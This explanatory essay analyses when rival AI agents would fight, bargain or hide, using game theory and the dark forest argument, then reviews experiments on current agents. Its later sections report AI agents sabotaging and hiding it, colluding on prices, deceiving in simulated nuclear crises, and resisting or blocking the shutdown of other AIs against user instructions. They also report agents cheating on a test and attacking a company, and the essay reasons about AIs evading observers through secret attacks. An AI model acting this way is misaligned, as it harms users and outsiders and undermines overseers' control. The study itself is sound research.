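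The risk that disclosure will expose a weakness seems more like a reason for delay, since conditional disclosure can in principle remove that risk once the agents have a box they both trust. But a secret way to break out of the box or escape one's own commitments may remain a problem. If A has found one, revealing it would destroy A's advantage, and B cannot make a deal about a flaw it does not know exists.

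Complexity may set a more permanent limit. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight might be to run simulations of it that require a lot of computation. Verifying that it had disclosed everything might be just as hard. Even with simpler AIs, DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that networks from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. Even if these problems rule out complete disclosure in some cases, a treaty may not need it. A and B could give a short program control over their power supplies and have it cut off whichever one attacks. They would then have to verify only that program and its connection to the power supplies.

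### Fighting before the tools exist

AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect rivals or design trustworthy successors. Clifton thinks early systems might be little better than humans at solving these problems. Even AIs that could make themselves transparent might hesitate, because the work takes time they could use to get stronger. If A stops to do this work and its chance of winning the data centres falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a fight is worth 30 to A instead of 50, so B can demand more. Both would gain by doing the work at the same pace, but each would have to trust the other not to use the time to get stronger instead.

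Even if this objection is right, the optimistic view would still hold later, but one AI could destroy all its rivals before then, leaving none to make treaties with. AIs could shorten the delay by first using cruder methods that don't require either side to understand the other's code, such as inspecting data centres or storing backups where rivals cannot reach them.

### Binding threats

The same devices that make promises credible also make threats credible. In the earlier dispute over chips worth 20, B could ignore A's threat to cut its power, because A would lose 5 by carrying it out, even though B would lose 30. Suppose A can now bind itself to carry out the threat, and four rivals in five give in, while the fifth has bound itself never to yield. The threat gains A an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15, so A makes it. One time in five, A cuts the power and the two sides lose 35 between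 them, so the ability to make binding threats has raised the average damage from 0 to 7 per dispute.

Clifton therefore doubts that giving AIs somewhat better ways to commit would reduce the damage from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would solve the problems of trust. Even then, agents could make incompatible commitments, since each may have to bind itself before it knows what the other has done, and inspection comes too late if both have already made commitments they can't undo.

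This objection shows that the ability to inspect and bind themselves is not enough to keep agents from fighting. They also need a fallback for when their demands clash. Clifton suggests layered commitments, in which agents whose demands prove incompatible move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that fails. Safe Pareto improvements serve the same purpose by making a clash less destructive. But an agent has to build in such a fallback before it makes its demand, when it may know very little about its rival.

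## How does deep uncertainty change the choice?

In most of the examples so far, agent A did not know exactly what kind of rival it faced, but it knew the odds. Economists call this risk. Under deep uncertainty, an agent cannot list all the possible outcomes or cannot give them reliable probabilities. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* uses a definition from Marchau, Walker and colleagues' *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2019). The definition covers situations where experts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how a system works, what lies outside it, or which outcomes matter and how much.

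Two AIs from different developers might know very little about each other when they first meet. A may be unsure about:

- B's strength, because B may hide some of its abilities or gain new ones suddenly
- B's goals, because many different goals would lead a weak B to behave in the same way
- B's reasoning, including whether it maximises expected utility at all and what it would treat as a provocation
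- the audience, which might include an ally of B or a stronger AI that neither of them has detected

Past cases are little help, because nobody has seen many conflicts between such agents. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, since A's improved ability to predict can be offset if B also becomes more capable and therefore harder to predict.

### One choice under several rules

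Suppose A can destroy B now and get a payoff of 40, whether B is peaceful or hostile. If A waits, it gets 100 from dealing with a peaceful B, but a hostile B destroys it and it gets 0. If A knows the probability h that B is hostile, waiting has an expected payoff of 100 × (1 − h), so A should strike only if h is above 60%.

Without a probability, A needs another rule. It could use maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is best. The worst result is 40 for striking and 0 for waiting, so A strikes. Or it could minimise its largest regret, meaning the gap between what it gets and the most it could have got if it had known what B was like. A misses out on 60 if it strikes a peaceful B and 40 if it waits and B is hostile, so it waits.

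Now suppose A can also build secure defences, which yield 90 if B is peaceful and 45 if B is hostile.

| Option | B is peaceful | B is hostile | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Build defences | 90 | 45 | 45 | 10 |

Building defences is the best choice under both rules. Whatever B is like, it is also better than striking, so A can reject striking without using any probabilities. Waiting is better than building defences only if h is below about 18%.

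This result depends on how good the defences are. If their payoffs were only 80 and 30, an A that judged by the worst case would again choose to strike, while one that minimised regret would still build the defences.

Both rules can also lead A to choose badly. An A that looks only at the worst case would strike even if peace were worth a million and almost every rival were peaceful. Minimising regret can make A's choice depend on an option it would never pick. Suppose A could prepare an ambush instead of defences, and the ambush yields 70 if B is hostile and 0 if B is peaceful. The largest regrets are now 60 for striking, 70 for waiting and 100 for the ambush. A therefore strikes, although it would have waited if striking and waiting had been its only options.

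Often A will know the odds only roughly. If it thinks h could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, waiting could be worth anything from 20 to 70, so A cannot tell whether waiting is worth more than 40. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent in this position should change course only if the alternative is better under every probability it considers plausible. This rule would tend to keep two agents at peace, but it might also keep them fighting if they were already at war.

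### Keeping options open

A can change its mind after waiting but not after destroying B. Arrow and Fisher studied this asymmetry in decisions about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more later has a reason to put off irreversible actions, even if they don't mind risk, because waiting lets them use what they learn.

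Suppose A thinks B is 65% likely to be hostile. If A had to choose once and for all between striking and waiting, it would strike, because striking is worth 40 and waiting only 35. But suppose A will learn B's intentions after one period, and a strike will still be worth 40 then. A can wait, then make a deal with B if B is peaceful and strike if B is hostile. Waiting is then worth 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 40 = 61. A would still wait even if the delay cut the value of a later strike from 40 to 8.

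This plan yields A either 100 or 40, so it is never worse than striking now, whatever the probabilities. But this holds only if A learns the truth before a hostile B attacks. If c is the chance that a hostile B attacks first, the plan is worth 35 + 26 × (1 − c), and A should strike at once if c is above about 81%. The same limit applies if c is the chance that a hostile B fakes the evidence and passes as peaceful, so keeping options open may be worth nothing against a skilled enough deceiver.

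Delay can also be irreversible. If B is about to hide copies of itself where A can't reach them, A may permanently lose the ability to destroy B by waiting. Striking and waiting would then both permanently remove options, so A can't choose between them by avoiding irreversible actions. A declining power considering a preventive war faces the same problem.

Disabling B may avoid the problem. Suppose A can switch B off and inspect it. If B is peaceful, A restores it, for a total of 80 after paying compensation. If B is hostile, A deletes it, for a total of 35. If the chance that B is hostile (h) is 65%, this option is worth about 51, compared with 40 for destroying B at once. Uncertainty about B's goals can therefore give A a reason to attack B but also a reason not to destroy it immediately.

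### The dark forest argument

The best-known argument for striking a stranger at once comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which also uses it to explain why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations. Its two axioms are that survival is a civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. Liu adds a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can be sure of the other's intentions or of how the other interprets its own, and a "technological explosion", in which a weak civilisation may suddenly overtake a strong one. He concludes that each civilisation is like an armed hunter in a dark forest, who moves silently and shoots anyone he finds.

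Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, turned this into a game and used a computer to check the proofs. The axioms alone do not produce the conclusion. Two civilisations that put survival first and share limited resources can still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, if someone enforces treaties, if defence is much easier than attack, or if they interact often enough to punish each other for cheating. Ou therefore adds five conditions:

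1. No authority can enforce agreements.
2. Nobody can verify anyone else's intentions.
3. Messages take a very long time to arrive.
4. A civilisation's abilities may jump unpredictably.
5. Striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival.

The limit on resources, which is half of Liu's starting point, plays no part in the formal model.

Even a small risk of attack can justify silence. Suppose that 10% of civilisations attack whatever they find, that attacks succeed 70% of the time, and that broadcasting raises a civilisation's chance of being found from 1% to 10%. Broadcasting then adds at least 0.09 × 0.07, or 0.63 percentage points, to its risk of extinction. If it counts extinction as a loss of 10,000, the added risk is an expected loss of at least 63. It should stay silent unless the benefits of contact, plus whatever it would save by not hiding, exceed that loss.

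Attacking requires a much stronger suspicion that the other side will attack. Suppose two civilisations have found each other, and a strike by either one succeeds with probability q. A successful first strike prevents the other side's attack. A failed one reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back. If the resources a strike uses are negligible compared with the loss from extinction, attacking makes sense only if a civilisation thinks the chance that the other will attack is above 1 − q. At q = 0.7, that threshold is 30%.

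If 10% of civilisations always attack and the rest choose, the result depends on q.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | Attack if the other's chance of attacking is above | Equilibria among the rest | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | All wait, or all attack | Wait |
| 70% | 30% | All wait, or all attack | Attack |
| 95% | 5% | All attack | Attack |

Here the safer choice is the one that does better if the other side, unless it is one of the 10%, is equally likely to wait or attack. Attacking is safer when q is above 45%. Even then, civilisations that have a choice would do better if they all waited.

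In the novel, each side's suspicion increases the other's. An earlier version of Ou's post accepted this and argued that any risk of attack, however small, would grow to certainty as each side took account of the other's fear, rising from 10% to 19%, then 27%, and so on. Ou withdrew the claim in September 2026 because it holds only if some peaceful civilisations would attack at almost any level of fear. If none would attack until the risk reached 30%, a 10% risk would stay at 10%. Schelling's spiral of mutual fear also depends on such thresholds.

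In one of Ou's two simulations, new civilisations copied the habits of survivors. With 10% of civilisations hostile and attacks succeeding 70% of the time, the share that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5%, as expected. Attacking almost died out too, even though the table marks it as safer. Most victims had not yet found their attackers, so attacking them removed few threats and exposed the attacker to other civilisations.

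In the other simulation, civilisations grew over time and used Ou's formulas to decide. Those that were not hostile attacked 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller, 1% of their equals, and none that were larger. They attacked weaker civilisations even when no civilisation was hostile, because doing so took few resources and carried little risk. When Ou made strikes use 100 times more resources, the attacks nearly stopped. When abilities were equal and never grew, no civilisation attacked first. These results depend on Ou's settings, and neither simulation allows alliances. Still, they suggest that a young AI is in more danger from a much stronger AI than equal AIs are from each other.

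### Objections and replies

Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that space is mostly transparent, so a civilisation could find others without waiting for a message. It could use telescopes and probes to look for large structures or machines that give off a lot of energy. If the most powerful civilisations destroyed whatever they found, they could check every star, and humans would probably not have survived. If instead everyone avoids building anything visible, it is unclear who would carry out the attacks.

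Hiding can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails, because Ou's condition for silence only requires that it lower the chance of being found. To examine who would attack, Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, consider many civilisations that would all benefit from an attack but would each prefer that another carry it out. As their number grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of attacking and v the benefit. If c is 10 and v is 100, this limit is 90%. But this assumes that a hidden civilisation can build the means to attack, which Smith doubts. Smith accepts that fear of a few exterminators could lead everyone else to hide, and objects only to the idea that becoming an exterminator is rational.

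AIs might also hide from one another. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) suggests that superintelligences might do this by not gathering too many resources. But an AI that limits its own growth would fall behind any rival that doesn't. Hiding would also be hard for an AI that needs whole data centres, since these use a great deal of electricity and people know where most of them are.

Another objection is that an attack reveals the attacker. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) lists four conditions an attacker must meet to escape punishment. It must identify every essential target, hit each one hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no third civilisation able and willing to attack it. Even if the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

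Distance makes it hard for an attacker to be certain about its target. Korhonen calculates that a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light years apart on average. An attacker's information would then be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, and the target might have built colonies in the meantime. Even a few survivors could deny the attacker lasting safety, since 5,000 people growing at 1% a year would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen gives about half that). The target might also be an advanced civilisation imitating a weak one to find out who attacks it.

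Korhonen adds that destroying a harmless civilisation brings no security, and attacking a dangerous one risks retaliation. This argument is less convincing when the victim is weak now but might become strong, because it cannot retaliate yet. In Ou's simulation, the strong attacked mainly such victims. Korhonen relies on the attack's long flight time, during which the victim can grow. An AI could attack another within seconds of finding it, so the victim would have no time to grow. But software can leave copies in many places, which makes survivors more likely.

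*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that hostility would be a rare anomaly. A planet that sends out colonies soon loses control over them, so it can be safe only within a cooperative culture whose members defend one another. The members don't need to keep weapons ready, because they can build them after an attack. That might work when attacks take centuries, but AIs would have to prepare their defence in advance. The argument also assumes that the cooperative culture came to dominate, which is the point in dispute.

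Critics can also reply that civilisations could talk. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that humans could translate an alien message, and argue that without communication two civilisations may fall into a Hobbesian trap, where each attacks because it distrusts the other. Even a message that both sides understand may be cheap talk. Ou suggests costly signals, such as giving up weapons for good. These work if a peaceful civilisation would make the sacrifice to be trusted and a hostile one would not. If trust is worth 30 to both, and a peaceful civilisation loses 20 by disarming while a hostile one loses 50, only the peaceful one disarms.

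This objection is much stronger for AIs than for aliens. Two AIs trained on human writing already share many languages, and they may be able to inspect each other's code. They can also respond to each other quickly. Suppose each side gets 3 per round from peace and 1 from mutual attack, and a side that attacks a peaceful partner gets 5. In Ou's model, the threat of endless retaliation deters attack if the per-round discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For civilisations that discount the future by 1% a year, this limits the round-trip delay to about 69 years. AIs on the same planet can exchange messages in a fraction of a second. But the threat only deters attacks that would leave the victim, or an ally, able to retaliate.

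### Fear of unseen stronger agents

The same ignorance can be a reason for restraint. *ASI Game Theory*, a post by tavurth, argues that the first superintelligence on Earth would probably not be the first in the universe. Older ones would be stronger and, if superintelligences tend to be hostile, might destroy any newcomer that showed itself to be dangerous. The post concludes that a rational superintelligence would cooperate, because the gain from hostile expansion is finite and the loss is potentially infinite.

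Jebari and Asker (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. If humans found one civilisation nearby, they should expect many more unseen. Since none of these had attacked, something might be holding them back, and humans would have less reason to strike first. But the neighbours may instead have failed to notice Earth, or their weapons may still be on the way.

Suppose that if A strikes B, there is a chance r that an unseen observer punishes A, lowering A's payoff by L. Striking is then worth 40 − rL, and A should strike only if the chance that B is hostile is above 0.6 + rL/100.

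| Cost of punishment, L | Chance of punishment, r | Value of striking | Strike only if B's chance of hostility is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18.5% | 32.6 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 30 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 4% or more | 0 or less | Never strike |

The first row uses Korhonen's 18.5% and assumes that the observer destroys A. A gets 0 if a hostile B destroys it, so it should also get 0 if the observer does, which makes L only 40. This risk therefore raises the threshold only from 60% to 67%. The loss is finite because an agent with finite possible gains can't lose more than those gains by dying. L can be larger only if the observer could also make A suffer or ruin something that B can't reach, such as A's projects elsewhere.

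The possible punishment has a larger effect on an A that judges by the worst case. If A considers an observer with L at 1,000, the worst result of striking is −960, so A waits, however unlikely the punishment is. The worst-case rule supports the dark forest if A considers only B, but it supports restraint if A also considers an observer. A cannot use the rule to decide which disasters to consider.

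Expected utility has a similar weakness when the losses are huge. If L is a million, a 1 in 25,000 chance of punishment is enough to stop A from attacking even a rival it knows is hostile. But A can just as easily imagine an observer that inflicts ten times that loss on anyone who fails to attack. Its choice would then depend on the ratio between two invented numbers. A could ignore any risk with a probability below, say, one in a million, but if it took a million separate risks of about that size, it would have a 63% chance of suffering at least one disaster. It could also limit how bad it rates any outcome, but then it would treat some enormous differences in harm as almost nothing.

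### What would the observer want?

Restraint also depends on the observer disliking aggression. The observer might instead be an enemy of B that rewards A for attacking, or a predator that looks for agents too weak or timid to fight. Suppose there is a chance w that an observer inflicts the loss L on A for waiting. If w equals r, the two risks cancel out and A is back at its 60% threshold. A commenter on *ASI Game Theory* makes this point, suggesting that a different reward function could almost reverse the argument.

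*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) gives a general version of this problem. Ten of sixteen earlier treatments of whether to strike first assumed that an agent knew everyone who could affect the outcome. Dam assumes instead that no agent can know it has found all the others, and that those it has missed may attack it, help it or attack its rival. Their response may depend on what the agent does.

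In Dam's main example, A wants to survive as long as possible and knows that B will attack it in every period after the first. With no one else around, A survives on average to see the start of 2.63 of the three periods if it strikes B and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking remains better whatever else A believes about unseen agents, as long as A thinks there is at most a 44.5% chance that one will act. Above that, the better choice depends on those other beliefs. With 200 periods after the first instead of two, the limit falls to about 4%, because an unseen agent has far longer to help or harm A.

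Above the limit, striking may still be the best choice, but A needs some view about what unseen agents would do. Without further assumptions, the limit is also below 50% for doing nothing and for collaborating, so Dam's result undermines simple arguments for restraint as much as those for attack. There is an exception if A has observed that every other course would destroy it.

Dam also shows that an attack can sometimes protect the attacker by drawing attention to it, even when the attack frightens nobody. In a contrived example, B is harmless, but a strong hostile agent that A has not seen is about to attack A. If A strikes B, it reveals itself to a weak hostile agent, which attacks A first and usually fails. The strong agent expects that A may already be gone, so it uses its single attack elsewhere. With Dam's numbers, A is still there at the start of 4.87 of the seven periods on average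 if it strikes B, and 1.97 if it does nothing.

These possibilities do not show that r and w are equal. Anyone who sees A destroy a harmless rival learns that A is dangerous, and Korhonen argues that even civilisations with no tie to the victim would not want such a neighbour. Witnesses have less reason to punish an agent for leaving others alone, though a predator might well attack one that looks weak. A would therefore probably do best to look peaceful and well defended, which is another reason to build defences. But if B has already attacked others, witnesses might welcome its removal, and fear of them would deter A much less.

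An AI on Earth knows some of its observers, so it doesn't have to rely on guesses about ancient superintelligences. Developers can shut it down, governments can cut off its data centres, and other AIs can refuse to deal with it. It can study how they have treated aggressive systems before, which turns part of the problem into ordinary risk. *Continuations* similarly argues for having many superintelligences, because each would expect the others to oppose any attempt at domination.

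However, an AI that fears observers could attack secretly instead of staying peaceful. With L at 400, an open attack that observers punish 10% of the time is worth 40 − 40 = 0 to A, but a quiet one that they punish 1% of the time is worth 40 − 4 = 36. Another commenter on *ASI Game Theory* suggests that a superintelligence might regard humans as hostile and remove them if it could do so quietly. An AI that fears observers might also prefer to deceive its rival or take control of it from within, because observers would see nothing to punish if the rival still appeared to be running normally.

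## What do current AI agents do when their goals clash?

Most theory concerns AIs that nobody has built yet. Since 2025, researchers have also tested existing AI agents in situations where they can attack, deceive or bargain with one another. Some agents sabotaged their rivals and hid what they had done, some made peace, and some gave up their own tasks to help other agents.

### Three copies with incompatible tasks

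Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model had to translate the same Python program, which ran on a shared computer. The researchers gave each copy a different target language and did not tell it about the other two copies. The tasks were incompatible because only one version could end up in use. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

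The copies could do anything the computer allowed. Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies protected their own work and sabotaged each other's, more aggressively over time. Some also hid what they were doing, for example by making their own programs look like another copy's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one copy won by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one copy gave up and refused to escalate. In a truce, all three agreed to stop or to settle the matter another way. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

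The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. It apparently counts as truces some episodes in which a Mythos model locked the others out and later restored their access. A lockout is a form of disabling that the winner can undo, so peace was still possible, but only if the winner chose to restore access.

The fighting began because each copy mistook the others for enemies when they were only following instructions. Once copies explained their instructions to each other, many apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to step in. Their tasks were still incompatible, but someone with authority over all three could decide between them. Fearon's states have no such authority above them, and two AIs with different owners might not either.

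In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 instead agreed to compare how well each version of the program performed and keep the best one. This contest is much like the mock fight that could spare two AIs a real one, and it raised the same problem of who sets the rules. The copy working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself not to be seen doing so. The losers accepted the result, although they could have gone back to fighting. This meant giving up what their users had asked for.

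### Collusion between competitors

Agents with opposed interests can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, which each could buy wholesale for 10. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. In theory, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting each other until none makes a profit.

Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One pointed out that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's publicly listed prices to the penny.

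Public prices can be enough for sellers to collude, because sellers can see when someone undercuts them and punish it. Suppose four sellers all charge 20 and share 100 customers, so each earns 250 per round. A seller that charges a penny less earns almost 1,000 once, but nothing afterwards if the others start a price war. Colluding is worth more if the seller's discount factor is at least 0.75. With eight sellers, each earns only 125 per round, and the discount factor must be at least 0.875.

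Copies of the same model did not always cooperate this well. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process a limited number of jobs. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

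Two copies of Tennenholtz's program cooperate because each one's choice depends on the other's text. Copies of a language model may think alike without this dependence. Their similarity makes them likely to do the same thing, but that could as easily be defecting as cooperating.

### Attack or do nothing

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave language models a much narrower choice. In each period, an agent could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from attacking while the other agent did nothing (best) to doing nothing while the other attacked (worst).

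Each of four models played 20 games in each of four conditions, for 80 games per condition. In the basic condition, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be and without exchanging messages. Chupilkin then changed one thing at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of individual agents that attacked.

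| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All games | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |
| Agents that attacked | 49 | 62 | 83 | 26 |

A third agent makes an attack more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because any of the three can start one. But the last row shows that the agents also became more willing to attack. Each had to trust two others instead of one, and their private reasoning expressed more worry that another agent would attack first.

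Standard game theory shows why knowing when a game will end can lead agents to attack. Suppose peace is worth 3 per period, attacking a peaceful opponent 5, mutual attack 1, and doing nothing while the other attacks 0. If the game continues after each peaceful period with probability p, lasting peace is worth 3/(1 − p), which is more than the 5 from attacking if p is above 40%. But if both agents know that period 10 is the last, each does better to attack in it. Waiting in period 9 is then worth at most 3 + 1 = 4, which is less than 5, so each attacks in period 9 instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so both attack in period 1.

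Gemini and GPT-5 wrote out versions of this argument, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end finished in the first period. With the numbers above, two agents that follow the argument get 1 each, but they would get 30 each if both ignored it for all ten periods.

The prompt may have encouraged attacks, because it ranked the outcomes without specifying whether payoffs added up across periods. An agent that took the ranking to cover the whole game would always do better by attacking, but one that expected a payoff in every period would have a reason to wait.

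Letting the agents exchange messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack. Expecting to talk seems to have made the agents more willing to wait. The content of the messages probably didn't cause the reduction, because 33 of the 34 attacks in that condition came in the first period, before either agent could read the other's messages. The messages may have helped prevent later attacks. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a period in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise.

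In the basic game, too, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, so the agents were judging a stranger. GPT-5 often judged by the worst case, and one of its agents explained that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. Sonnet waited to see whether the other agent would cooperate. Chupilkin warns that the models produced these explanations under instructions, and that the explanations may not reveal why the models acted as they did. But the models' choices were very different, so the agents had no common tendency to attack strangers.

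### Deception and threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

The models often deceived each other. On average, their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. When the level of conflict was low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. It did something more aggressive than it had announced 70% of the time at medium levels and 60% of the time at high levels. Honesty in small matters and deception in large ones is close to what follows from Axelrod's reasoning about when to use a deception. Claude's opponents did not adjust to this pattern,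 although it was visible in their records of past turns.

Anthropic tested more directly whether models notice that someone is lying to them. An agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, which the agent could discover only by comparing reports. In tests where the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The ability to detect lies seems to vary a lot between models, and newer ones generally did better.

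Threats seldom worked in Payne's crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and demonstrations as well as strikes. When the action was at least as severe as using tactical nuclear weapons, they de-escalated 18% of the time. Payne found that opponents typically escalated in response. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games.

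All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents turned into all-out war. An agent that regularly escalates close to all-out war can therefore cause far more destruction than it intends.

None of the models used any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. In Fearon's model, by contrast, a side that would do badly in a fight concedes whatever it must to avoid one. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

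The rules may also explain this behavior. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so conceding probably brought a model closer to defeat without securing a lasting agreement. Payne also gave the models roles to play. One leader had a reputation for being unpredictable, and in some scenarios Payne told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A model that never conceded may have been playing its role well.

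GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It won six of those eight games, but lost all four games without one. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its most extreme actions was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. This fits the effect of a known endpoint in Chupilkin's games, since an agent about to lose has little reason to protect a future relationship. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

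Games between copies of the same model also differed. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only once, so these games are weak evidence of how either model would usually treat its own copy.

### Killing for energy

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), put language model agents on a simulated grid, where each died when it ran out of energy. The agents could move around, collect energy, share it, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

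In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect. An agent that stayed still used 1 unit per step, so it could last about 20 steps, or up to 40 if it killed the other immediately. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test but told the agents, in one extra sentence, that they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked after the extra sentence |
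|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of the trials. One agent apologised to its victim before attacking and explained that it needed the energy to survive.

Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its aggression elsewhere reflected a real survival instinct. But the result may only show that its choices depended heavily on wording. There also seem to have been only six trials per condition, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times without the "game" sentence and once with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would still occur about 8% of the time.

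A second test casts more doubt on the survival instinct. Agents were told to fetch a treasure, but had to cross a deadly poison zone to reach it. GPT-4o and three other models went ahead in only a third of the trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always did. A strong wish to survive cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro was willing to kill another agent for energy in half of the earlier trials, but always willing to die for a treasure. It may have done whatever the prompt made most prominent, since the rules told agents that they could kill others to get their energy.

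### Protecting other AIs

Current AIs don't seem to treat each other mainly as rivals. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another AI from shutdown, even though this went against their users' instructions. Nobody had asked them to protect it, and their only information about it was that it existed and how it had behaved towards them in the past.

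The models protected other AIs most often when those AIs had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%. But they protected AIs they recognised as uncooperative too. They also tried harder to preserve themselves when another AI was present.

This is evidence against AIs having a general urge to eliminate one another. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat an AI that interfered with their goals, because the protected AI did not compete with the model for anything. The copies in Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, sabotaged each other because their tasks conflicted. The same model might protect another AI from humans in one situation and lock it out of a shared computer in another. Two AIs that protect each other may also be harder for humans to control than two that fight.

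### Sacrifice for a group

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each of them to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and began looking together for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

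Many of the agents that took the risk believed they had little to lose, because they had seen a forbidden answer and thought the test would disqualify them for it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's conclusion: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had almost used up their computing budget and sometimes putting them under heavy pressure.

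One agent, however, planned a risky experiment but cancelled it minutes before finishing. It estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%, and thought the result would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases.

Having little to lose explains which agents volunteered, but it doesn't explain why any of them did. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its sacrifice would raise the chances of 100 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group would gain one pass and lose only 0.02 of a pass. But an agent that cared only about its own result would still refuse, because it would lose its 2% chance and gain nothing.

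*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agents learned in training to give up their own reward to help others. Suppose five agents train together and each receives the sum of all their scores. An agent with a 20% chance of solving its own problem lowers its expected score on that problem by 0.2 if it gives up. If this raises each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points, they gain 0.4 together. The total rises by 0.2, so training rewards the sacrifice. The agent might then keep the habit in a test where agents don't share scores.

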